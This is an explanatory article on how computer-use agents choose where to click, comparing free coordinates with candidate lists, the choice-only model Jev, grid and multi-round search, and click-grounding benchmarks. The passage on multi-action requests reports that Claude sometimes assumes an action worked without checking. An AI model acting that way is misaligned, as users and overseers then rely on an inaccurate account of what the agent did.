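# How computer-use agents choose click targets from a list of screen positions, and where that design fails

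## How an agent turns a screenshot into a click

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, pressing keys and scrolling. It works from screenshots, sometimes along with a description of the page or window, so it can operate programs that offer no other interface. Its success depends heavily on where it clicks, because an agent that correctly decides to save a file still fails if it clicks the button next to "Save".

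Grounding is researchers' term for finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. There are two broad ways to do it. The model can write out the click position itself as a pair of numbers, called free coordinates. Or a program can first produce a finite set of elements, points or regions, called the candidate list, and the model must choose from it.

Choosing from a list is the older approach in some parts of the field. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to systems such as MindAct, a 2023 web agent that ranked the elements of a page before a language model chose among them. The design drew new attention in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that only chooses among supplied options instead of writing text.

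### The loop around the click

With either method, the click is one step in a cycle. *Chart the Invisible* (2026), a paper about targets hidden outside the visible screen, divides the cycle into observation, decision and execution. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's goal and, usually, a record of earlier actions. The model returns an action. An ordinary program, the executor, turns that action into a real mouse or keyboard event. Then it takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the program reaches its step limit.

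The model requests a click, and separate software performs it. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use tool*, the developer's application receives each request from the model Claude, carries it out and sends back the result. Google's *Computer Use* describes a safety system that can mark an action, such as accepting a cookie banner, as needing the user's confirmation. The developer's program must then ask the user before it clicks.

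Some interfaces let the model return several actions at once, for example a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. But the executor may not treat a misplaced click as a failure, because the mouse event itself succeeded. It then types the text into whatever the click selected. The model can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot, and Anthropic also warns in the same documentation that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

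### Free coordinates, in pixels or in thousandths

In Anthropic's interface a left click is a call named left_click with a field named coordinate. One example in the documentation has the value [512, 742], meaning 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. These are pixels of the screenshot, and the screenshot may be smaller than the screen, because the interface rejects images above a certain size. For a screen of width *W* and height *H*, the sample code shrinks the image by the factor

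$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1568}{\max(W,H)},\ \sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{W\,H}}\right)$$

and the executor divides the model's coordinates by *s* before it clicks. On the 1512 × 982 screen in that code, *s* comes to about 0.88, and the model gets an image of 1330 × 864 pixels.

Google's model instead gives each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 999, whatever the size of the image, and the executor converts it to pixels by computing *x* / 1000 × width and *y* / 1000 × height. On the recommended 1440 × 900 screen, a click at (500, 300) lands on pixel (720, 270). The sample code names an older model, but the Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4 models use the same grid, according to the documentation of Orgo, a company that rents out computers for agents to operate. *Gemini Computer Use Integration*, a guide from the cloud-browser company Browserless, warns developers about the difference from OpenAI's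 and Anthropic's models, which return pixels.

Both units are accurate enough for an ordinary button. The 0–999 scale lets the model ignore the image size, but it rounds positions slightly (to steps of 1.44 pixels across a 1440-pixel screen). The choice of unit matters less than whether the executor applies the right conversion.

Anthropic's troubleshooting advice separates conversion errors from perception errors. If clicks are always off in the same direction, the executor usually didn't rescale the coordinates. If they land in the right area but miss, the target is probably tiny, or shrinking the screenshot destroyed detail or distorted its proportions. If they hit the wrong element entirely, the instruction was probably ambiguous or there was a look-alike nearby. A candidate list can remove the first problem and much of the second, but it does little about the third.

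### Where a candidate list comes from

Somebody has to make the list, and there are four common sources.

The list of positions can come from the structure of the interface. A browser holds each page as a tree of elements, called the Document Object Model or DOM. Browsers and operating systems also maintain an accessibility tree, which describes the controls on screen for screen readers. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a mobile phone agent that selects the visible, enabled and interactive elements from the accessibility tree. Each candidate gets an identifier, a description and a complete operation for the executor to run. If two controls look alike, the description includes nearby labels to tell them apart. This method depends on a good tree being available. *GUI-JEV* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such information is not consistently available across desktop applications,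 so its system works from the screenshot alone.

The screenshot itself is a second source of candidates. A program can run text recognition or an object detector over it and list each word or icon it finds. Gan and colleagues cite OmniParser, a 2024 screen parser, as an example of a tool that supplies elements to agents this way. This method needs no support from the application, but it leaves out any icon the detector misses.

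The program can also divide the screen into cells, or its horizontal and vertical axes into bins, regardless of content. Dong and colleagues' system, for example, chooses one of the patches into which the model already divides the screenshot, then a cell in an 8 × 8 grid inside that patch, and converts the result to the 0–999 scale. Cells cover everything on the screen, including things missed by trees and detectors. However, a cell label such as "row 2, column 5" lacks the description that helps the model choose a list entry such as "Save, button".

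Finally, a model can propose the points. *Bel* (2026) takes several proposed actions, draws each point as a translucent red circle on its own copy of the screenshot, and uses Jev to estimate how likely each action is to be correct. *ScopeAct* takes its main list from the accessibility tree, but a separate reasoning model can add coordinates for taps and drags that don't correspond to any listed control. These systems still use free coordinates, which one model generates and another evaluates.

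The list quickly becomes outdated, whatever its source. Item 3 may be a different button after a dialog box opens, so *ScopeAct* rebuilds the list after every interaction and discards the old identifiers.

### Clicking Save, three ways

In a made-up example, a text editor fills the 1512 × 982 screen described above, and its toolbar has four buttons in a row: New, Open, Save and Print. Each button is 32 pixels wide, with 4-pixel gaps between them. Save runs from 180 to 212 horizontally and from 60 to 84 vertically, so its centre is at (196, 72). The instruction is "click Save".

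| | Free coordinates in screenshot pixels | Free coordinates from 0 to 999 | Candidate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | The instruction and the screenshot | The instruction and the screenshot | The instruction and four entries (1 New, 2 Open, 3 Save, 4 Print), with or without the screenshot |
| What it returns | (172, 63) | (130, 73) | 3 |
| What the executor does | Divides both numbers by 0.88 and clicks at (195, 72) | Converts thousandths to screen pixels and clicks at (196, 71) | Looks up entry 3 and clicks the centre of its rectangle, (196, 72) |

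All three hit the button, but they fail in different ways. If the executor in the first column doesn't divide the coordinates by 0.88, it clicks at (172, 63) on the real screen, which is on Open. The user gets a file dialog even though the model made no mistake.

Small errors also matter less with free coordinates. The model could be a dozen screenshot pixels too far left or right and still hit Save, whereas being off by one in the list means clicking Open or Print. In exchange, a correct choice from the list puts the click at the exact centre of the button, because the executor has the button's coordinates. Some executors, such as the one in Jev Ultrafast, a browser agent built on Jev, don't use a pointer position at all and act directly on the element in the page.

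A model that writes text can also use a list. The agents that Gan and colleagues study get a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn on it (a technique called Set-of-Mark) and write a short command such as click(6). That command takes five tokens, the chunks of text a language model produces, and each token needs its own pass through the model, even though nearly all of the command records a choice among eleven action types and a few dozen boxes. The command also gives the executor no explicit probabilities for the other boxes, so the executor can't easily distinguish a confident choice from a near tie.

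To click correctly, an agent needs a list that contains at least one correct click and a model that chooses it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains a correct click, and selection accuracy is the share of those cases in which the model chooses correctly. If the editor draws its toolbar as a single picture and the accessibility tree has no entry for Save, even the best model can't choose it. Save may also be inside a closed File menu. *Chart the Invisible* notes that when a target is hidden, an agent that keeps choosing among the visible candidates may force a wrong click when it should act to reveal the target. The list should therefore include entries for scrolling, waiting and stopping as well as for buttons.

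### Models that can only choose

Jev takes the list design to its end point, because choosing is all it can do. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, use their title phrase for the general type: the caller sends a state, which can be text or structured data, and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options. The model returns a probability for every option and no free-form text. They add three conditions:

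- The answer covers exactly the options in the request. Unlike the labels of a conventional classifier, these can be new each time.
- The model can answer several questions about the same state together, each without access to the answers to the others.
- The probabilities are the product. The calling program should rank them, compare them with a threshold or pass doubtful cases on, instead of just taking the top answer.

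Jev entered early access in mid-September 2026. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three question types. A Choice picks an option from a list. A Score rates the state on a rubric, which is a set of described levels. A Noul, the company's word for a yes/no question, returns the likelihood that a statement is true, as a number between 0 and 1. In the toolbar example, the state would hold the goal and the four controls, and a Choice question would ask which control to use. Jev might give Save 0.94 and split the remaining 0.06 among the other three controls. A developer could also ask a Noul question about each control and pick the one with the highest number.

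At its release, Jev could not answer "172, 63" because it had no means of writing numbers as text. Anyone who wanted a click from it had to offer that click as an option. Offering every pixel was impossible because the shrunken screenshot in the example has more than 1.1 million pixels, and Tang and Zheng give the limit as 255 options per question. Version 1.14 later added a question type that returns a rectangle around a target in an image. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference profile of the company, reports that TypeSafe considers this question type suitable for prototypes.

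One reason to restrict an agent to a list of positions is speed. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch announcement by TypeSafe's founder, reports that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. An agent waits for a response at every step, so twenty clicks would take up to ten seconds of model time with Jev and at least a minute with a frontier model. These figures somewhat overstate Jev's advantage, because a click command is much shorter than a typical answer from a frontier model. Gan and colleagues timed their own small text-writing agent, with 4 billion parameters, at 0.234 seconds of model time per step on simple web tasks. Jev's price advantage is clearer. Almeida lists $0.042 per million input tokens and no charge for output, while the language models in the same comparison start at $0.20 per million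 for input alone.

The remaining reason is that the output can't be malformed. A model that writes its actions can produce a command that the executor can't parse, or choose box 41 on a screen with thirty boxes. Jev can't do either. Almeida even writes that it "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the narrow sense that Jev can't choose an option that isn't listed. Developers could get the same guarantee before Jev. Tang and Zheng point to constrained decoding, which restricts a text-writing model to outputs that fit a given format, and describe a choice among listed options as its simplest case.

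None of this makes the choice correct. "Open" is a valid answer to the question about the toolbar, so the executor will click it even if it is the wrong button. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) draws the same distinction between a valid output and a right decision, and cites early tests in which answers depended on what the options were called. Early studies don't suggest that the format improves accuracy either. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted within nine days of the release and found Jev's clearest gains in latency and cost, with accuracy gaps remaining on harder tasks. This evidence is very early, and few of the papers concerned clicking.

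Developers adopted Jev before better evidence was available. Ling and colleagues counted 2,170 public projects using it by 22 September, of which 175 were agents that operate web, desktop or mobile interfaces. Other companies now sell similar interfaces, including OpenAI's *Decisions*, which selects from fixed options and scores text and images, and Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions*, which include a model for classification, rubric scores and true-or-false questions. Deciding whether to act at all may be harder for an agent than choosing which button to press. One study reviewed by Tang and Zheng found that it was substantially harder for a tool-using agent than choosing among the actions. For example, if the file is already saved, the agent should not press any toolbar button, even though all of them are valid options.

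## What a finite list of positions can and cannot reach

Coverage and selection accuracy combine by multiplication. Suppose an agent makes *N* click decisions. In *C* of them the candidate list contains a correct click, and in *K* of them the model chooses one. The model can't choose a correct click that isn't there, so all *K* successes fall among the *C* covered cases, and

$$\frac{K}{N}=\frac{C}{N}\times\frac{K}{C}$$

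The hit rate, the share of all decisions that end in a correct click, equals coverage multiplied by selection accuracy. With 90% coverage and 95% selection accuracy, the agent hits 85.5% of its targets. At the same coverage, a model with perfect selection accuracy would hit 90%.

The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any list and any model. But developers usually can't change one factor without changing the other. Adding entries can raise coverage, but it also gives the model more wrong entries to choose from.

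Whether missing candidates or wrong choices cause more errors depends on the system. *MHVF* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has a vision-language model propose several click positions, zoom in on each and check the results. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of web pages, at least one candidate was correct in 84.2% of cases and the final click was correct in 80.0%, so when there was a correct candidate, the system chose correctly about 95% of the time. Missing candidates caused 15.8 of the 20 percentage points of error, and wrong choices caused 4.2. On VisualWebBench, another web benchmark, the system missed the link for "browse poetry categories" in one case because its candidates stayed on a heading.

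*RankGround* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cuts the screenshot into nine overlapping crops. A small model ranks the crops, and a larger model clicks inside the top one. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens, at least one crop contained the whole target in 99.75% of cases, but the small model ranked such a crop first in only 88.2%. The larger model's click hit the target in 71.0%.

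A model that writes coordinates instead of choosing from a list can still supply a short list if a program runs it twice. *MVP* (2025) tested one such model on ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots with and without a 28-pixel border. Adding the border moved the model's clicks by 193 pixels on average. A single prediction was right 49.8% of the time, and at least one of the two was right 57.5% of the time. The agent benefits from the second prediction only if it can tell which of the two to use.

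### When the target is missing

A model that returns probabilities over a closed list has to divide exactly 1 among the entries. The usual method is the softmax function, which turns a score *z* for each entry into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities show how the entries compare but not whether any of them is good.

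In the toolbar example, suppose the model gives Save a probability of 0.94, Open 0.04, and New and Print 0.01 each. If the accessibility tree then loses its entry for Save and the other three keep their proportions, Open rises to 0.04 / 0.06 = 0.67. An executor that accepts anything above one half will click Open, even though it is no better a match than before.

Models do answer with some confidence even when a list has no correct option. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave text-based lists of this kind to Jev and a similar model, Liquid d1. Both answered every time, and their top choice had a mean probability of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task.

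The simplest remedy is to add an entry for "none of these". This lets the executor scroll, take a new screenshot or ask for help instead of clicking the wrong thing, though it doesn't raise coverage. Tang and Zheng cite a mobile agent that returns control to its planner when the model chooses "done" or "blocked". The entry works only if the model chooses it when none of the listed positions is right. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) found that Jev chose "none of these" on 7% of simple arithmetic problems whose answer was missing, though it did so reliably on some other tasks.

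A program can also use a separate yes/no prediction for each candidate. The probabilities of "yes" don't have to sum to one across the candidates, so all of them can be low. The executor then needs a threshold below which it doesn't click. Chen and colleagues use this kind of prediction only to rank the candidates, so their system still clicks when every candidate scores badly.

Free coordinates have the same problem if the model can return only a pair of numbers. The grounding prompt in *T2T Technical Report* (2026) therefore asks for a true-or-false field called "present" along with the point. *SparkUI-Parser* (2025) gives its model special reject tokens for elements that aren't on the screen, and the program skips the coordinates when one appears. A missing target is a problem for any interface that gives the model no way to refuse, but with a closed list, the target can also be visible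 on the screen and missing from the list.

### How many points a grid needs

A grid of points can't leave out an element the way an accessibility tree or detector can, but a small target can fall between its points.

Take a regular grid with spacing *s* in both directions and a target *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high. If *s* is no more than *w*, the target always reaches at least one column of points. If *s* is larger, the target can fit between two columns. The same goes for rows and *h*, so the grid is certain to hit the target only if its spacing is no more than the target's shorter side. With wider spacing and a randomly placed target, the horizontal and vertical chances multiply:

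$$P(\text{hit})=\min\left(1,\frac{w}{s}\right)\times\min\left(1,\frac{h}{s}\right)$$

This is the grid's coverage. The next table gives it for a 16 × 16 pixel icon and for the 32 × 24 Save button from the toolbar example.

| Spacing in pixels | Points at 1920 × 1080 | Points at 3840 × 2160 | Coverage of the icon | Coverage of Save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,160 | 32,400 | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 3,600 | 14,400 | 44% | 100% |
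| 48 | 920 | 3,600 | 11% | 33% |
| 96 | 240 | 920 | 3% | 8% |

The first entry is 120 columns times 68 rows, with the number of rows rounded up from 67.5 (1080 / 16). Many high-resolution displays enlarge the interface. If the icon grows to 32 pixels on the larger screen, 8,160 points are enough there too.

Fan and colleagues report that a tenth of the icons in ScreenSpot-Pro are no more than 16 pixels wide. But Jev allows at most 255 options per question, which even on the smaller screen is only slightly more than the 96-pixel grid needs. For longer lists, TypeSafe describes a procedure that scores the options independently before making a final choice, but Tang and Zheng found no study that had tested it.

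When targets are smaller than the spacing between points, the coverage formula simplifies to roughly the number of points times the share of the screen that a target occupies. Fan and colleagues found that the average ScreenSpot-Pro target fills about 0.065% of the screen, so the centres of a 4 × 4 grid should hit about 1% of targets. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculated the actual share as 1.39% in *PixelOne*. Their trained models chose the cell containing the target's centre about 68% of the time, but a click at the centre of that cell would nearly always miss the target.

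A very fine grid has a different drawback, because many of its points fall on the same button and divide the probability among them. Tian and colleagues give the example of ten pixels inside the target with a probability of 0.09 each and one pixel outside it with 0.10. The target has 90% of the total, but an executor that clicks the most probable pixel misses. Adding the probabilities of neighbouring points before choosing would avoid this. Chen and colleagues do something similar by grouping nearby predictions and adding their weights.

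### Searching in rounds

A program can reach fine positions with short lists by having the model choose several times. It divides the screen into a 4 × 4 grid and the model chooses a cell. It then divides that cell into 8 × 8 smaller cells, the model chooses again, and the program repeats the 8 × 8 step once more. This gives 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 divisions along each axis, or 65,536 final cells, from three lists with a total of 144 entries. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, each final cell is 15 pixels wide and 8.4 high. A click on the centre of the correct cell hits any target at least that large, including the 16-pixel icon. Tian and colleagues use this division in a search model that helps to train their faster model.

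However, every round has to succeed. If the model chooses correctly 95% of the time in each round, given that the earlier choices were right, the whole search succeeds in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of cases. To reach 95% overall, each round needs about 98.3%. The model can't recover from a wrong first choice, because the target is outside the enlarged region and therefore missing from the remaining lists. Unless the lists have a "none of these" entry, the model makes two more choices inside the wrong region.

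The cuts between regions can cause errors of their own when they run through a target. Fan and colleagues measured how often a single region contained the whole target. With four separate quarters of the screen it was 93.0% of the time, and with sixteen separate cells only 85.9%. Their nine crops are also each a quarter of the screen, but neighbouring crops overlap by half, which raises the figure to 99.75%. Half-overlap guarantees a complete view of any target up to half as wide and half as high as a crop. (The paper states the guarantee for any target smaller than a crop, but one that is 0.8 crops wide can stick out of every crop.)

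#### Keeping two branches

The program can keep the best two cells and search both. Suppose the right cell ranks first 95% of the time and second 3% of the time. If the program keeps two cells after each of the first two rounds, the target is still in one of the kept cells in 0.98² ≈ 96% of cases. If the final choice is right 95% of the time, the agent hits 91% of its targets, compared with 86% when it keeps only the best cell.

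The final choice is now harder, though, because the model must compare cells from different crops, and at least one of those crops may not contain the target. If its accuracy on this choice falls below about 89%, the agent would do better with one branch.

The comparison can go wrong because each crop has its own closed list, so some cell must come first even if the target isn't in the crop. Suppose a wrong crop gets 0.55 in the first round and the right crop gets 0.40. In the second round, the top cell in the wrong crop gets 0.90, and the correct cell in the right crop gets 0.70. Multiplying the two rounds gives 0.50 for the wrong cell and 0.28 for the right one. To correct for this, Tian and colleagues also multiply each score by the estimated probability that the target is visible in the crop. If that probability is 0.10 for the wrong crop and 0.95 for the right one, the right cell wins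 with a score of 0.27 against 0.05.

Extra branches have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In Fan and colleagues' system, one of the top three crops contained the target in 94.7% of cases, compared with 88.2% for the top crop alone. But when they ran the clicking model on the top two crops and kept the click with the higher confidence, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 64.0%, and with three crops it fell to 56.9%. They concluded that the model's confidence in its coordinates wasn't comparable between crops.

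In Chen and colleagues' system, by contrast, searching up to four initial regions instead of one raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 47.5% to 53.9% with a general-purpose model and from 64.1% to 66.6% with a specialised one. The system marks each candidate on an enlarged view and checks whether it matches the instruction. This suggests that searching extra regions helps when the program has a good way to compare them, though the two systems differ in other respects. With the specialised model, the full procedure processed nearly six times as much image data as a single zoom.

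### Choosing the row and column separately

Another way to shorten the list is to ask for the row and column in separate questions. The 16-pixel grid on a 1920 × 1080 screen then needs 120 column options and 68 row options instead of 8,160 points. Even on the 3840 × 2160 screen, the 240 columns and 135 rows each fit within Jev's limit.

Some models always use the same number of bins along each axis, so each bin covers more pixels on a larger screen. With 128 bins, each would be 15 pixels wide on a 1920-pixel screen and 30 on a 3840-pixel one. On the larger screen, the centre of the correct bin could miss a 16-pixel icon. Tian and colleagues describe two models with a fixed number of bins, GUI-Decisions and GUI-Swift, that use the probabilities of neighbouring bins to refine the position.

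Separate questions also lose information about which rows go with which columns. Suppose a 3 × 3 grid contains four look-alike icons, at row 1 column 2, row 1 column 3, row 2 column 1 and row 3 column 1. The model can't tell them apart and correctly gives each a probability of 0.25. Row 1 contains two of them, so its probability is 0.50, and so is that of column 1. The program then multiplies the row and column probabilities:

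| | Column 1 (0.50) | Column 2 (0.25) | Column 3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.50) | 0.25, empty | 0.125, icon | 0.125, icon |
| Row 2 (0.25) | 0.125, icon | 0.0625, empty | 0.0625, empty |
| Row 3 (0.25) | 0.125, icon | 0.0625, empty | 0.0625, empty |

The agent chose the top-left cell, although it was empty. Both answers were accurate, and the error came from combining them. A single list of all nine cells would have given 0.25 to each icon and nothing to the empty cells, so the agent would at least have clicked an icon.

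This can happen only on ambiguous screens, where no cell has more than half of the total probability. If one cell does, its row and column each have more than half too, so it also has the highest product. But professional software often has many similar icons on screen. Fan and colleagues' ranking model chose the wrong crop for 41.9% of targets in Origin, a plotting program whose toolbars contain many similar chart icons.

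Asking for the row first and then for the column within that row solves the problem. In the example, the model would choose row 1 and then choose between columns 2 and 3, which both contain icons. The second question depends on the first answer, so the program can't send both in the same request, and the agent loses some of the speed it gained from short lists. The program could also keep the few cells with the highest products and check each one for a matching icon.

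### Actions that need more than one point

One correct point is enough to complete a click, double-click or right-click, so the list only needs to pair each point with a type of action. Other actions need more than one point, and benchmarks provide little evidence about them. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks reduce grounding to short descriptions of a target and miss fine-grained manipulation.

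A drag needs a start and an end. A list limited to 255 options can include every ordered pair from at most 16 points. Choosing the two points separately takes fewer options, but the second choice should depend on the first, for the same reason as with rows and columns. If the places to drop an item appear only once the drag has begun, the executor also has to press the mouse button, take a new screenshot and let the model choose the end point before releasing the button.

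Selecting text requires two positions between characters, but an accessibility tree may list a whole paragraph as one entry. A paragraph of 600 characters has 601 possible boundaries and 180,300 possible selections. The program could let the model choose the first and last word, or narrow down each boundary in rounds, first by line, then by word, then by character. The executor could then set the selection through the application or with the keyboard, so it doesn't have to click a gap a few pixels wide.

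With a slider, the list may contain the handle but not the value to set. If the track is 200 pixels long and runs from 0 to 100, each unit is two pixels wide. The list could instead offer values, which the executor would set directly where the application allows it. It could also offer small steps up and down, with a check of the slider after each one. Offering only multiples of ten would make the list shorter, but no choice could then set the slider to 37.

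Drawing is the hardest case, because a freehand line is a sequence of points with no fixed length. Even with only 250 available points, there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of ten. The model could build the line by choosing one point at a time from a list that includes "lift the pen", but it would have to make a decision for every point. A rectangle or straight line takes only one drag with a drawing tool that needs just two corners or ends. For other shapes, it may be simpler to let another model write free coordinates, as *ScopeAct* does for taps and drags that its list of controls can't express.

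## How click accuracy is scored

The hit rates in the previous section come from single-click benchmarks. Each item consists of a screenshot, an instruction such as "click the new project button", and a box that someone has drawn around the correct element. The model returns one click, and a program checks whether it falls inside the box. The benchmarks don't run the software in the screenshot, which makes them easier to administer, but they don't measure what the click would have done.

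### The four benchmarks in use

ScreenSpot-v2, which covers phones, desktops and web pages, is a corrected version of ScreenSpot. The original has 1,272 instructions on over 600 screenshots (*Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, 2025). Yuan, Yao and colleagues report in *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) that 11.3% of the items were re-annotated to fix wrong boxes and ambiguous instructions. The benchmark is now nearly solved. In their tests, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, a specialised grounding model, scored 96.3%, missing 47 items.

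ScreenSpot-Pro (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original ScreenSpot, mainly because its targets are smaller. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, against 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 2560 × 1440 screen, that is a square about 51 pixels wide instead of 272. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications and three operating systems. To collect them, the researchers asked people with at least five years' experience of a program to work as usual and press a shortcut key to record a task. A tool then laid a screenshot over the screen, and the expert immediately drew a box around the target and wrote the instruction. At least two annotators reviewed each item. Part of the difficulty is artificial, because the experts had monitor scaling turned off. Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary use.

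When ScreenSpot-Pro came out in early 2025, the best existing model scored 18.9% on it. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) reports 85.33% for a system that consults a second model when the first model's clicks on the full screen and on a zoomed view disagree. That score put the system at the top of the official leaderboard in November 2026. The paper also cites higher scores for two systems that use proprietary general-purpose models, 87.9% for GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 and 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

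For OSWorld-G, Xie and colleagues took screenshots from earlier agents' runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of whole tasks. Annotators who knew the software drew the boxes and tested doubtful cases in the real program, which took about half an hour per item. Some items require a click between two particular characters, and in 54 of the 564 items the requested target isn't on the screen. A refined version keeps the screenshots but rewords the instructions so that following them requires no knowledge of the software. For example, it might describe a floppy-disk icon where the original instruction was only to save the file.

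*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 open-source desktop programs. Annotators recorded themselves doing tasks, then labelled the elements in screenshots taken just before an action, with an average of 71 boxes per screenshot. Of the benchmark's 5,479 queries, 1,772 name the target, 1,772 describe its function, and 1,935 give its position relative to a neighbour ("What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"). The best score at its release was 25.5%.

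| Benchmark | Items | Targets | Leading score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | About 2% of the image (original ScreenSpot) | 96.3%, UI-Venus-1.5-8B |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 0.07% of the image | 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra |
| OSWorld-G | 564, including 54 with no target | From whole panels to the gap between two characters | 88.4%, GroundCascade (refined wording, 510 visible targets) |
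| UI-Vision | 5,479 | One of about 71 labelled elements | 72.3%, GroundCascade |

### What point-in-box accuracy leaves out

All four benchmarks normally use point-in-box accuracy. The scoring program reads the coordinates from the model's answer and converts them to pixels of the original screenshot. It gives the click 1 if it lies inside the box and 0 if it doesn't, then averages over all *N* items:

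$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[x_i^{\min}\le x_i\le x_i^{\max}\ \text{and}\ y_i^{\min}\le y_i\le y_i^{\max}\right]$$

If the model returns a box, Li and colleagues use its centre as the click. An answer that the program can't read usually counts as a miss.

In the toolbar example, a click at (195, 72) is inside the Save button and scores 1. A click at (214, 72) falls in the gap between Save and Print, does nothing, and scores 0. A click at (124, 72) also scores 0, but it lands on New, which in a badly designed editor could discard the user's unsaved text. An agent can usually try again after a harmless miss, so two models with the same accuracy may differ a great deal in how much damage they do.

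The box used to score a click is somewhat arbitrary. *FineState-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can set controls to a given state, uses one box for the whole control and another for the part that changes its state. A click can be inside the box for a whole slider and still fail to move it. When two people drew these boxes independently, the median overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 83.5% for the whole control but only 68.0% for the part that changes its state.

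Point-in-box scoring also can't grade an answer that needs an area. *PointerBench* (2026) therefore scores regions separately. The predicted box must contain at least 90% of the true box, and at least 70% of the predicted box must lie inside the true box. This rule is stricter about cutting off part of the target than about including a small margin around it.

Instructions whose target isn't on the screen get little attention. Xie and colleagues added over 2.6 million examples of such impossible instructions to their training data, but their model still rarely refused. *POINTS-GUI-G* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal scores for several 2025 models on the 54 impossible OSWorld-G items, and the highest is 18.5%. Many later evaluations drop these items. A benchmark that accepts only a click on a visible target also can't reward an agent for revealing a hidden one.

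### Grading a click by its effect

Interfaces often provide several ways to do the same thing, so Yuan and colleagues count a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the annotated target.

The test program opens a page in a browser, clicks a point and records the first of these effects that applies: the browser goes to another address, a new window opens, the page sends a request that could change data on the server, a dialog appears, the visible page changes, or nothing happens. The program blocks navigation and data-changing requests so that every click starts from the same state. It clicks several points in and around each element, and a coarse grid of points over the whole page, to map what each part of the page does. The most common effect inside the annotated box, ignoring clicks that do nothing, becomes the standard for that target.

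They applied this to 94 pages of Gitea, a site for hosting code, and 56 pages of an online shop built with Django Oscar. On Gitea, 17.7% of 4,970 working targets didn't match their boxes, because another element had the same effect, at least a tenth of the box did nothing, or the clickable area extended beyond it. On the shop, 31.2% of 1,224 working targets didn't match. Duplicates caused most of these mismatches, such as a product's picture and title that open the same page.

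The researchers then executed the clicks of three strong models on 3,586 Gitea items and 1,147 shop items. ScreenSpot-v2 has only screenshots, so they judged a sample of 360 missed clicks from 11 models by eye, without seeing which model made each click. Two independent reviewers checked 60 of those clicks and agreed closely. The table gives accuracy in percent under both rules; the ScreenSpot-v2 figures are estimates.

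| Model | Gitea, box | Gitea, effect | Shop, box | Shop, effect | ScreenSpot-v2, box | ScreenSpot-v2, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

About one in five clicks that the box rule rejected on Gitea did the right thing, as did about one in three on the shop. Scoring clicks by their effect therefore raises scores, but the measured gains on Gitea are probably too low. UI-Venus had 130 clicks there that worked despite landing outside the box, worth 3.6 points, but its score rose by only 2.0 points because some clicks inside the box didn't have the expected effect. Most of that difference looks like measurement error, since even clicks on the exact centre of the box failed in the same way 1.9% of the time.

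The instructions may have made duplicates unusually likely, because "click the link" plus the link's text fits every link with that text equally well. The researchers had a language model rewrite them as tasks, such as going to the admin configuration page. With the rewritten instructions, box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% on the shop still worked.

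In the ScreenSpot-v2 sample, 14.4% of the judged misses on web pages were actually correct, compared with about 1% on phones and desktops. The share was also higher for strong models (20.6%) than for small ones (2.9%), because a strong model's remaining "errors" are more often clicks on a duplicate or a label.

Correcting the scores changes the rankings little. On ScreenSpot-v2, the correction adds 0.2 to 1.8 points depending on the model, and the top four of the 11 models keep their places. Three pairs of small models swap order, but the models in each pair were within 0.8 points of each other, and the uncertainty is too large to say which is better. On the shop, GTA1-7B moves from just behind Qwen3-VL-8B to just ahead. The correction matters mainly because published differences are small. Yuan and colleagues found a median gap of 1.15 points across 58 comparisons between a new model and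 the strongest earlier model of its size.

Candidate lists made from page structure have this problem because they include two links to the same page as separate entries. If the model chooses the link without the annotated box, the benchmark records a selection error even though the agent did what the user wanted.

### Why scores from different papers don't match

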